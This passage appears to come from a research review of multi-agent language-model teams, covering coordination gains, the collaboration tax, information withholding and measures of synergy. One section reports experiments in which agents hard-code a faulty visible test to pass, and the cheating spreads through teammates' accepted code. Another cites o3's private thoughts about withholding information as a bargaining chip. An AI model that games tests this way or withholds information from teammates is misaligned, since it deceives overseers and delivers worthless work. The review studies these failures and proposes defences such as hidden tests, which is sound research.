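To find these strategies, o3-mini read transcripts of the team's attempts at 15 problems from the 2024 AIME, diagnosed what had gone wrong and proposed changes. If the team solved the original problem with a changed strategy, it tried that strategy on five others. Pappu and colleagues then settled on a fixed set of ten strategies that worked on different problems. In one strategy, the members find solution methods that suit the problem, divide the methods among themselves and compare the results. For each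 new problem, the team ran all ten strategies, and o3-mini chose among the solutions.

A second team (Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-4.1) learned its own strategies from 25 science questions. The table gives average scores over five tests for the first team and three for the second.

| | Mathematics and physics | Knowledge and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest member, one attempt | 48.8% | 65.9% |
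| Strongest member, ten attempts and a vote | 55.4% | 67.5% |
| Three copies of one member, using the team's strategies | 56.0% | 70.9% |
| One member playing every role, with about the team's budget | 58.7% | 72.1% |
| Perfect choice among the members' separate answers | 59.0% | 79.6% |
| Team | 66.7% | 72.8% |

The perfect choice is right whenever any member's own answer is right, so a team that only picked among those answers could not beat it. The first team beat it by 7.7 points, which means some of its right answers must have appeared after the members gave their own. In one competition problem, all three members started with wrong answers. o3-mini had the central idea but miscounted, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, Claude Sonnet 4 checked the correction, and the team submitted the right answer, 3,840.

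This is strong evidence that selection isn't the whole explanation, but extra attempts could still explain the result. The perfect chooser had only three answers to choose from, one per member, while the team produced ten candidate solutions after much more reasoning. On the 2024 AIME problems, a control with no communication between agents, in which a single model made ten attempts and a vote decided the answer, scored 75.8%. That also beat the perfect choice among three answers, which scored 73.3%. A stricter test would let the perfect chooser pick from as many independent answers as the team's budget allows.

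The team leads by 8 points at equal budgets, which is the fairer comparison. Some of that lead comes from mixing different models. Three copies of o3-mini using the same strategies scored 56.0%, slightly worse than one o3-mini playing all the parts, so the benefit appeared only when the team combined different models. To separate the effect of conversation from the effect of mixing models, Pappu and colleagues could have spent the same budget on separate attempts by all three models and used o3-mini to judge them.

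The second team had almost no lead at equal budgets, 72.8% against 72.1%. It produced right answers more often than it recognized them, with at least one of its ten candidates right on 87.9% of problems. That figure overstates the team's ability on multiple-choice questions, where varied guesses will often include the right option.

To measure how easy it is to recognize good reasoning on each test, Pappu and colleagues showed ten outside models one right and one wrong solution from the team and recorded how often the models picked the right one. Across eight tests, this rate had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the team's improvement over its strongest member. A plausible explanation is that if members can't tell a good correction from a bad one, discussion can replace a right answer as easily as a wrong one. But eight tests are too few to establish this, and nobody has yet made solutions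 easier to check and measured whether the team improves.

### Building on partial progress

Agents can recognize progress more easily when the environment reports it. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* with 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, in which a player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. Completing a level confirms that the player has understood something. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model that rarely finishes these games alone. Team members shared a folder, claimed different approaches and adopted a teammate's only after seeing clearly better results.

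Teams of five completed 8.0% of the games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. By Park and colleagues' calculation, it would take 33 independent agents to match the team. All the team's successes came from four games, and their figures imply the following rates for each:

| Game | Best of 5 independent | Team of 5 | Best of 33 independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP85 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
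| FT09 | 40% | 100% | 99% |
| AR25 | 8% | 20% | 52% |
| SB26 | 8% | 15% | 52% |

The 33 agents match the team's average by doing much better on two games and failing completely on another. The estimate of 33 is also uncertain, because AR25 and SB26 each had just one success in 64 independent attempts. One more success in each game would have lowered it to about 21.

LP85 is much better evidence. Thirteen of 20 teams completed it, while none of the 64 independent agents did, even though together they used far more tokens than any one team. A single agent with five times the usual number of moves succeeded at most 10% of the time.

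A simple model shows how sharing can have such a large effect. Suppose a task has two stages. Agent A would take 2 hours on the first and 8 on the second, and agent B would take 7 and 3. Each needs 10 hours alone. If they share the result of each stage as soon as either has it, they need only 2 + 3 = 5. In general, with Xᵢⱼ the time agent i needs for stage j,

time for the best independent agent = minᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ,

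time for the team = Σⱼ minᵢ Xᵢⱼ.

The second can't be larger than the first. The two are equal with a single stage, and the gap tends to grow with the number of stages. In the s3 maze, by contrast, independent agents caught up once there were eight of them, because a single agent could often reach the exit alone.

In the model, agents can tell when a stage is complete, pass on the result without extra work and keep searching in different ways afterwards. Real teams did worse than agents working alone when these conditions didn't hold. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that often give no reliable sign of partial progress, pairs scored 60.7% and the better of two independent attempts scored 62.4%. This comparison favours the independent agents, because the better of their two results was always counted, while the pair had to submit one. In the ARC games, independent agents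 also led until each agent had used about 400,000 output tokens. On LP85 and SB26, five agents sharing one agent's allowance of moves did worse than one agent alone.

Part of the gain might come from agents claiming different approaches at the start, even if they exchanged nothing afterwards. Park and colleagues did not test independent agents that had been assigned approaches in advance. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because agents also built on each other's work in a task about packing shapes into a rectangle. One agent proposed favouring positions that touch more of the shapes already placed, but its own version was too slow to help much. A teammate rebuilt the method from the message and made it fast, and a third extended it to count contact with the rectangle's walls. The best of 20 such teams scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 single agents, which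 used the same total number of agent-hours.

### When agents copy too much

Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, got a much less encouraging result with agents that each pursued their own reward. Ten agents chose repeatedly among 25 options with unknown average payoffs, and could pay tokens to see what a peer had chosen and earned. The comparison counted every token that every agent spent:

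social advantage at cost C = average reward with observation − average reward without it,

with both populations having spent C tokens in total. An agent that copies a discovery doesn't pay for the search behind it, but the population does.

Observing peers provided useful information, since a simple hand-written algorithm earned significantly more reward when it could do so. Three language models showed no significant gain, with differences in reward at equal cost of +0.14 ± 0.33 for Qwen3-14B, +0.37 ± 0.34 for Ministral-3-14B and −1.24 ± 0.45 for GPT-OSS-20B. In 93% of cases, the option that GPT-OSS agents copied was better than any they had found themselves, but once they could see good options, they stopped looking for better ones. Some Qwen agents spent so long deciding whether to copy that they ran out of tokens before choosing anything.

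In a second experiment, agents wrote and revised instructions for themselves and could copy a peer's. When copying was allowed, GPT-OSS-120B used a third fewer tokens while learning, but its accuracy for the same number of tokens was only 0.14 ± 0.35 percentage points higher. Jha and colleagues distinguish learning *efficiently* (getting more from each token) from learning *effectively* (beating independent learners that use the same number of tokens). A population can become more efficient just by stopping its search early. By the end, the five agents' instructions in a typical GPT-OSS population all descended from a single early revision, while independent agents kept nearly five separate lines.

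These agents had no shared goal and weren't told to try different things, whereas the ARC teams shared a goal and were told to keep some variation after adopting a teammate's idea. Either difference, or the difference in task, could explain why communication helped only the ARC teams. It would be useful to test the same instruction on the self-interested agents, particularly since forcing them to explore raised rewards for some models but didn't give them a reliable lead over solo learners.

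### Better teamwork or better individuals

A team can also improve during training because each member has become better at the task. Testing the agents alone and together, both before and after training, helps distinguish this from better teamwork. Suppose the agents' score alone rises from 40% to 55% and the team's score rises from 45% to 62%. The team has improved by 17 points, but its lead over the same agents working alone has grown only from 5 points to 7.

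MAPoRL's agents improved when working together but not when working alone, which is what better teamwork should produce. ReMA's two agents did worse than a single trained agent.

Developers can also replace one trained member with an untrained model. If the score falls, the substitute might be a bad teammate or just worse at the task. A better substitute is a model trained alone until it matches the original member's solo score. If the team still does worse with that substitute, individual skill can't easily explain the drop.

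*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest case to classify. It trains two models side by side on problems without an answer key. Each model writes 12 answers to every problem, and an answer earns a reward if it matches the other model's most common answer. The models never exchange messages or see each other's reasoning. In the version below, one model also trains on reworded questions. The table gives each model's average score on seven tests that it takes alone.

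| Model | Before training | Rewarded for matching its own majority | Rewarded for matching its partner's majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% |

Most of the improvement also appears when a model trains on its own majority answers. Training with a partner adds 0.8 to 3.4 points. Yang and colleagues tested whether using two models explained this gain. They trained each model in a pair separately on its own majority answers, to keep the total training equal, and then combined eight answers per question from each pair. The Co-RL pairs were still 2.0 to 3.1 points ahead.

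The partner therefore made a difference during training, because models from different families make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues give an idealized example in which one model is right 90% of the time on half the problems and 20% of the time on the rest, and its partner has the opposite strengths. A model that trains on its own majority answers strengthens whichever answer it already favours, so each model ends up right on half the problems. If they train on each other's majority answers, both end up right on all the problems, because their probabilities of being right add up to more than 1 on every problem.

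By the same mathematics, if one model is right 60% of the time and the other 30%, both converge on the wrong answer because the two rates sum to less than 1. The better model would have stayed right if it had trained on its own majority answer.

The trained models work separately, so none of this is a coordination gain. Combining their answers by a vote is one of the controls that a team has to beat. Co-RL shows that a partnership can improve a pair of models without either learning to work with others. Testing each model alone reveals this, but testing only the pair before and after training would not. *Compositional RL* (2026) describes a method that does reward a model for the outcome of a live collaboration among several models. An improvement there could come from better collaboration, better individual answers or both, so solo tests are just as necessary.

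### When the team improves only the score

All these controls rely on a higher score meaning better work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when it doesn't. Agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent could pass all the visible tests only by cheating, for example by making its program return the wrong answer for that one input.

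Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and preregistered the design and predictions of each. In most of them, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which was marked "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

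Another experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Luna's higher starting rate seems to come from a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate experiment, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 solo agents to cheat.

The team beats separate agents on the visible tests, but the extra passes are all worthless. A GPT-4.1 agent passes 9% of the time without a cheat to copy, so at least one of four independent attempts would pass about 31% of the time. With one accepted cheat in the record, each agent passes 86% of the time. The lead remains after controlling for extra attempts and disappears when the record is empty, so the agents do influence each other.

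Much of this influence doesn't depend on having a teammate. When Vaid presented the same cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it appeared to come from a teammate. The record gives agents both a working method and a sign that others approve of it. Both seem to matter, because adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, with nothing else changed, cut copying from 96% to 68%.

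An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record also cheated, so catching the cheat was only a partial defence. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record.

Cheating could also carry over to a new problem. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on a new one whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

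In networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' code, one planted cheater was enough to start cheating spreading. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, even though nothing was marked as accepted. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But on the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

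Whether agents cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. About four-fifths of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how often a real team would start cheating.

Scoring the final work with tests that the agents can't see controls for this kind of gain. Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes such tests. Hidden tests matter even more during training. Vaid's agents had fixed weights, but a team reward based on the visible tests would reinforce the agent that cheated, the teammates that copied it and any message that helped the cheat spread.

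## Why teams lose what one agent could do: inability and unwillingness

Even with honest scoring, a team may do worse than one of its members would alone. Sun and colleagues designed their split puzzles to measure this *collaboration tax*, which is the score of one agent with all the information minus the score of two copies of that agent with half the information each. If the single agent scores 0.90 and the pair scores 0.60, the tax is 0.30, or a third of the solo score.

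A developer who wants to narrow the performance gap between a team and a single agent needs to know what causes it. The agents may be bad at asking for facts, combining them and checking the result, or they may be capable of all this and still not help each other.

### Why the tax is usually positive

Sun and colleagues prove that the tax can't be negative if the single agent is ideal, because that agent could simulate the pair's whole conversation and give the same answer.

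Real models make mistakes, and a second agent may catch one that the first would miss. On constraint-satisfaction puzzles, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than one, and the same was true of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The pairs also had more chances to correct themselves, since a single agent reviewed its answer once, while a pair could exchange messages up to 50 times.

### The size of the tax on 32 puzzles

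Sun and colleagues' puzzles fall into three families. Eleven are spatial, such as finding a route through a maze. Another eleven are relational, such as answering questions about a family tree. The other ten involve constraints, such as fitting meetings into people's calendars. Eleven models attempted each puzzle 50 times in each condition, with these average scores:

| | Spatial | Relational | Constraints |
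|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, information already merged | 0.748 | 0.897 | 0.867 |
| One agent, given the two halves separately | 0.699 | 0.869 | 0.841 |
| Two copies, with half each | 0.426 | 0.697 | 0.738 |
| Collaboration tax | 0.322 | 0.200 | 0.129 |

The tax averaged 44% of the solo score on spatial puzzles, 24% on relational ones and 15% on constraints. A single agent that has to merge the two halves loses at most 0.05 (second row of the table). At least 80% of the tax therefore appears only with a second agent, so difficulty in merging the information can't explain most of it.

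All eleven models lost the most on spatial puzzles and the least on constraints. This may be partly because mistakes spread further in spatial puzzles. An early wrong step in a route spoils everything after it, and the scoring program gives credit only for the part before the mistake, whereas a wrong answer about one cousin doesn't affect the answers about other relatives.

Stronger models generally lost less. GPT-5 scored 0.994 alone and 0.932 with a copy of itself, a loss of about 6%, while the weakest models lost roughly half. Sun and colleagues report that the loss falls steadily as capability rises, but their chart ranks the models by average loss, which guarantees a steady trend. The weak models' figures are also harder to interpret. GPT-4o mini scored only 0.575 alone, so many of the puzzles were already too hard for it.

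### Four ways a conversation fails

In one attempt, two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to find a route across a grid. The first could see the left side and the start, and the second could see the right side and the goal. The first asked where the goal was and what the right half looked like. The second replied with a combined map and a route whose first move was to square (3,4). It wrote that this square was open, although its own map showed a wall there. It ended the conversation in the same message.

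Sun and colleagues look for four things in a conversation like this:

- **Grounding:** every claim comes from something that one of the agents was given. An agent that invents a wall fails here.
- **Querying:** at least one agent asks the other for a specific fact, as the first agent did.
- **Integration:** before proposing an answer, an agent sets out the facts from both halves together, as the second agent did with its map.
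- **Re-derivation:** the agent that receives the answer works through it again before the conversation ends. The first agent never got the chance.

The paper presents this attempt as a failure of re-derivation, but it could also count as a failure of grounding, because the claim that (3,4) was open had no support either. Such overlaps are common, with at least two of the four things missing in 67% of failed attempts. In 13% of failed attempts, all four were present.

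A language model did much of this analysis. GPT-4o mini wrote 700 descriptions of what had gone wrong in failed conversations, and a program clustered them into 16 themes. Sun and colleagues grouped the themes into the four stages, and a judge model then labelled every conversation. To check the judge, four experts labelled 100 conversations without knowing the scores. The judge's agreement with the experts' majority view, measured by *Cohen's kappa* (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was about 0.7 for the first three stages and 0.51 for re-derivation.

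That is good enough to show broad patterns but less reliable for individual conversations, especially since the experts themselves agreed only moderately about grounding (0.40 on a similar scale). The judge also had the right answers, which could have made it more likely to find fault with the conversations of pairs that had failed.

GPT-4o mini also extracted the final answers for the scoring program. It probably made more mistakes on long conversations containing several proposals than on a single agent's answer, which would make the tax look larger than it is.

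### How much better instructions recover

If the four stages cause the tax, making agents follow them should reduce it. Sun and colleagues added four instructions to the prompt. Agents had to cite a source for each claim, ask a specific question in their second message, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute a partner's answer before accepting it. They then removed one instruction at a time. The table shows the share of the tax that each version of the prompt recovered.

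| Instructions | Spatial | Relational | Constraints | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 27% | 41% | 53% | 38% |
| Without citing sources | 37% | −2% | 46% | 28% |
| Without asking | 12% | 18% | 28% | 18% |
| Without combining facts | 30% | 28% | 55% | 36% |
| Without recomputing | 2% | 3% | 29% | 10% |

Rechecking seems to matter most, because the other three instructions recovered little without it. The differences between families are much less certain. For relational puzzles, for example, the 95% confidence interval around the 41% runs from about 3% to 79%.

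Across ordinary conversations, combining facts was the best single predictor of the tax, but surprisingly, removing the instruction to combine them made almost no difference. Perhaps the other instructions led agents to combine the facts anyway, or perhaps agents tend to write a combined summary when the conversation is already going well.

The overall recovery may be smaller than 38%. In the main results, the average score rises by 0.079, but in an appendix it rises from 0.402 to 0.439, less than half as much. If the appendix is right, the instructions recovered closer to a fifth of the tax. The instructions also increased the amount of text by 43%, even though the number of turns fell from 18.2 to 15.9, so some of the benefit could come from additional computation.

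Even a modest recovery is evidence that the agents could already do some of what they had been failing to do, because the instructions did not change the models' weights.

### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

Copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored only 0.352 together. Sun and colleagues also paired the model with each of three stronger ones, running each pair twice and changing which model spoke first.

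| Strong model | Two copies of it | Mixed pair, average of both orders | Midpoint between the strong and weak pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.731 | 0.642 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.732 | 0.611 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.802 | 0.723 | 0.577 |

The mixed pairs did better than the midpoint, so a strong partner makes up for some of a weak one's failings. The strong partner can ask the questions, combine the facts and check the answer, as long as the weak one reports its half correctly. This dependence on the weak partner may explain why all three mixed pairs scored about 0.73, even though the strong models scored 0.80 to 0.93 when paired with themselves. With only one weak model and three strong ones, though, the similar scores could be a coincidence.

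Sun and colleagues also calculate Shapley values for these pairs and find that each model's share is lower than the score of a pair made of two copies of that model. This is weak evidence about teamwork, because it happens whenever the mixed pair scores less than the sum of the two same-model pairs' scores. For GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano, that sum is 1.284 and the maximum score is 1, so the result was unavoidable.

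### A task in which helping is free

Two agents solving a split puzzle succeed or fail together, so neither has an obvious reason not to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a task in which helping benefits only the other agent, without making the helper worse off.

Ten copies of a model work for a simulated company for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with its own set. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces and pays $10,000. A public directory lists who holds each piece. Agents can send as many requests and replies as they like, and they keep the pieces they send. Every agent is prompted to maximize the company's total revenue and to cooperate, but the prompt also includes a board with each agent's own revenue.

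The best strategy is to request every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. Each task then takes two rounds, one to collect the pieces and one to submit. Ten agents with two tasks each at a time can therefore complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A simple program that followed this strategy completed 204.

Teams of o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model in early 2025, completed 34 tasks, or 17% of that total. Teams of o3-mini, a smaller and weaker model, completed 50%. Across eight models, general capability barely correlated with performance, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

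### Automating one side of the exchange

A low score could mean agents don't reply to requests, or that they don't make the right requests or submit finished tasks. Yadav and colleagues separated these causes by having a program take over one side of the exchange. When the program makes all the requests, agents only have to reply and submit, so a low score suggests they aren't replying. When it answers them all instead, agents only have to ask and submit, so a low score suggests they can't do the task.

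The first three columns below show the percentage of the 204 tasks completed. The last column shows the share of agents' written private thoughts that contained language about withholding, bargaining or putting their own tasks first.

| Model | Agents do everything | Program makes requests | Program answers requests | Thoughts with such language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 39.3% |
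| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 8.1% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 0.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is a clear case of inability, because it did well when the program made its requests but badly when it had to make them itself. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, GPT-5 mini and o3-mini can do the task but withhold information from one another.

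This is doubtful for o3-mini. Its teams did much worse when the program made the requests than when the agents did everything, and unwillingness to share would have hurt them in both cases. When the agents did everything, they answered 95% of requests. They may instead have struggled with the number of messages. The program asks every agent that holds a given piece, so each agent receives about seven requests in the first round, and more later as copies spread.

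The agents also failed to submit some tasks for which they had every piece. When the program made the requests, o3 submitted only 43% of these tasks and o3-mini 61%, although both submitted all of them when the program answered requests instead. A crowded inbox could explain this failure, but withholding can't, because the agents already had everything they needed.

An unanswered request does not always do harm, since another agent may already have sent the piece. With clearer instructions, DeepSeek-R1 teams answered only 57% of requests but still completed 82% of the possible tasks.

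### Evidence about motives

o3's private thoughts give a better reason to suspect it of bargaining. In one, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". In another, it planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", even though senders keep their copies. The prompt describes sending as a way to "transfer" information, so o3 may have bargained because it misunderstood the rules and thought it would lose whatever it sent.

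The count of such thoughts is rough because a program searched for set phrases and words, including "leverage", which would also match a harmless plan to leverage sales data. But such errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between o3's 39.3% and o3-mini's 0.1%. In the runs that supplied o3-mini's thoughts, its teams completed only 27 tasks on average, even though those thoughts hardly ever mentioned withholding.

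Yadav and colleagues then tried two remedies, spelling out the best strategy in the prompt and paying the sender a $1,000 bonus for each piece it shared. If agents are capable but unwilling, the bonus should help more than the strategy prompt.

| Tasks completed | Original | Clear instructions | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79 | 157 | 137 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 |

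Only o3 fits this prediction. GPT-5 mini and o3-mini gained at least as much from clear instructions as from the bonus, which suggests they had partly failed to work out what cooperating required. Even for o3, the bonus may have worked partly as a hint that sharing was important.

The revenue board may also have encouraged competition. Hiding the board, public system messages and the agents' earlier thoughts raised GPT-5 mini's output by 49% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%. Because all three were hidden at once, the effect of the board alone is unclear.

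### Withholding in the MAST taxonomy and later studies

Both of these studies use tasks designed to require sharing. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied what goes wrong in more ordinary systems by examining seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. Six people helped develop the resulting list, MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), which sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the work.

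Information withholding made up only 0.85% of the failures. MAST defines it by what the agent fails to share, whatever the reason. Agents in a shared workspace have less private information to withhold, so the low figure doesn't contradict the results from split puzzles. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applies MAST to newer systems, notes that some kinds of failure can occur only if agents communicate. If agents send each other no messages, they can't ignore any, so a low rate of ignored messages may not mean that a team cooperates well.

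Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied agents that work for different people or organizations and can't see each other's files. Their 2,500 runs used much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they found no case of an agent checking a teammate's factual claim against a source on its own initiative. This resembles the missing re-derivation in the split puzzles, so the problem persists in better models.

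Many of these agents also failed to ask their peers for information. In legal tasks, whether an agent contacted its peers depended mostly on whether the prompt said that a peer held the missing document. One agent wrote that it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it. A peer had the report, but the agent had never contacted that peer. Someone who read only the final document couldn't tell whether the agent had made a mistake or lied.

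Annotators agree more about the kind of failure than about which step caused it. For MAST, the kappa between a model judge and human experts was 0.77. In *CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents as teammates, a model's labels matched those of experts in 48 of 50 cases. Three people labelling failures for *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reached an agreement score of 0.62 for the main category. But *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found much less agreement when three annotators picked the steps that caused a failure. Of the steps that at least one of them blamed, all three agreed on only 16.2%, and 56.1% were blamed by only one. This disagreement is a problem for any training method that penalizes individual messages.

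### What each diagnosis implies for training

None of these studies trained the agents, so their lessons for training are untested. Redesigning the system may be enough in some cases. Cemri and colleagues raised success by 9.4% and 15.6% with two design changes, though they also call for training aimed at specific failures.

If agents can't ask, combine or check well, they need practice at tasks where those skills affect the score. Checking is the hardest to teach this way, because it uses tokens every time and helps only when a teammate is wrong. The team reward in the s3 study, for example, deducts up to a quarter of a successful team's score for token use. If a team would normally use half its token allowance and checking uses another 5% of the allowance, a success scores 0.8625 instead of 0.875. Even if the check catches every error, it raises the average score only when unchecked errors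 would ruin more than about 1.4% of attempts. Teams that train with reliable partners may therefore learn not to check. A developer could prevent this by planting false reports during training.

If agents can help but don't, the reward needs to change. A team reward gives each agent credit for its teammates' success, so agents don't learn to stay silent as they have under individual rewards. A bonus for every piece of information sent is riskier. With Yadav and colleagues' bonus, Gemini 2.5 Pro sent more pieces than its teammates had requested. The extra pieces did no harm because the program ignored duplicates, but training with such a bonus could easily teach agents to spam. CoSIR's reward avoids much of this risk by giving credit only for information that the recipient lacks.

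The right reward also depends on whom the agent works for. A negotiator should keep its client's highest price secret, but an agent should not hide the source of a cyberattack from investigators. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, two agents agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten checks of the outcome. The vendor's agent still received only 4 out of 10 for conduct because it had revealed confidential details about the cause of the fault, a problem that training it to share everything would have made worse.

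It is therefore safest to use "withholding" only to describe behaviour, meaning that an agent had a fact a teammate needed and didn't send it. To show that the agent was unwilling, a researcher would have to rule out other causes, for example by telling the agent that it keeps its copy of a fact after sending it, or by reducing the number of requests it receives. If the agent still sends nothing until sharing benefits it, unwillingness is the likelier explanation. The distinction matters because an overloaded agent may share freely once it receives fewer requests, whereas one that has learned to bargain may keep bargaining with new partners.

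## Measuring whether agents' actions depend on one another

A task score shows whether a team succeeded, but not how. Two teams could each write a program that passes 80% of its tests, even if the agents in one team kept adjusting to each other's code and the other team's program used only one agent's code. Even a clear coordination gain shows only that interaction helped, not which agents depended on which.

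To measure whether agents' actions depend on one another, researchers can search the recorded actions for statistical patterns. This takes no extra runs, but a pattern can have several causes. Changing one agent's action and rerunning the rest of the task gives firmer evidence but requires extra runs.

### Mutual information, redundancy and synergy

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. For X and Y,

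I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

summed over every combination of values. If X and Y are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y), so every logarithm is zero and the total is 0 bits. If X is a fair coin and Y always matches it, the total is 1 bit.

Two agents can carry information about an outcome in different ways. If both always match a coin, either agent reveals the result, and seeing the second adds nothing. That is one bit of *redundancy*. *Synergy* is information that the agents carry jointly and neither carries alone. The standard example is exclusive-or, in which the outcome is 1 if the two agents choose differently and 0 if they choose the same:

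| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If each agent's choice is an independent toss of a fair coin, knowing one choice leaves the outcome at 50–50, so each choice alone gives 0 bits of information about the outcome. The choices together determine the outcome, which amounts to one bit of synergy.

Most cases are mixtures. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the information that two sources carry about an outcome into four parts:

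I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy.

The information X₁ provides about Y by itself, I(X₁; Y), is the redundancy plus the part unique to X₁, and the same holds for X₂. That makes three equations with four unknowns, so we need a separate definition for one of the parts. Williams and Beer defined redundancy by taking, for each possible outcome of Y, the smallest amount of information that any source provides about it, then averaging over the outcomes. A simpler rule, *minimum mutual information*, sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y).

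The coding team's program passes its tests only if both the helper function and the main program are good. If each is good half the time, the two parts together carry 0.81 bits of information about the result, and each alone carries 0.31. The simpler rule divides the 0.81 bits into 0.31 bits of redundancy, nothing unique to either part, and 0.5 bits of synergy.

### A guessing game without messages

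Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in teams of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the team wins if the guesses add up to a hidden target. The agents can't send messages, see each other's guesses or find out how many teammates they have. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

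Agents that all behave alike usually lose. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 73, and every agent keeps halving the range that remains. All ten guess 25, then 12, 6, 9, 7 and 8. The last two guesses give totals of 70 and 80, and the team can alternate between them forever. It wins only if its members don't all guess the same number, for example if seven guess 7 and three guess 8.

Riedl ran 200 teams with each of three prompts:

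- The plain prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range.
- The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- The theory-of-mind prompt kept the personas and told agents to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. (Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others think.)

Riedl compared each guess with an equal share of the target and sorted the differences into high and low. Three tests then looked for dependence:

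- The *pair test* measures the synergy that two agents' current guesses carry about both agents' next guesses.
- The *whole-group test* uses the group's error V, which is the total minus the target. Its score is I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁), where Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's current guess. The score is positive if the current error predicts the next one better than all the separate guesses do, added up. A negative score is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts shared information once for every agent that carries it.
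- The *triplet test* measures how well three agents' guesses predict the next group error, and how much better they do than the best two of the three.

To see what scores would arise without real coordination, Riedl shuffled the data in two ways. The first swaps guesses among the agents within a round, which keeps every total but destroys lasting roles, such as one agent always guessing low. The second shuffles the rounds in time. According to the paper's appendix, it moves short blocks of rounds for all the agents at once, which preserves their alignment within each round, even though the shuffle is supposed to destroy their alignment with each other. A higher score on the real data than on this second shuffle therefore shows that the order of the rounds mattered, which would be true even if each agent reacted to the public feedback on its own. As a further check, Riedl subtracted the behaviour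 of simulated agents that only halve the range.

### What the three prompts changed

Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts, so the task score alone would have suggested that the prompts made no difference. The other measures did change:

| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that passed the pair test | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Whole-group score above the shuffled data | yes | yes | yes, but weaker (p = 0.02) |
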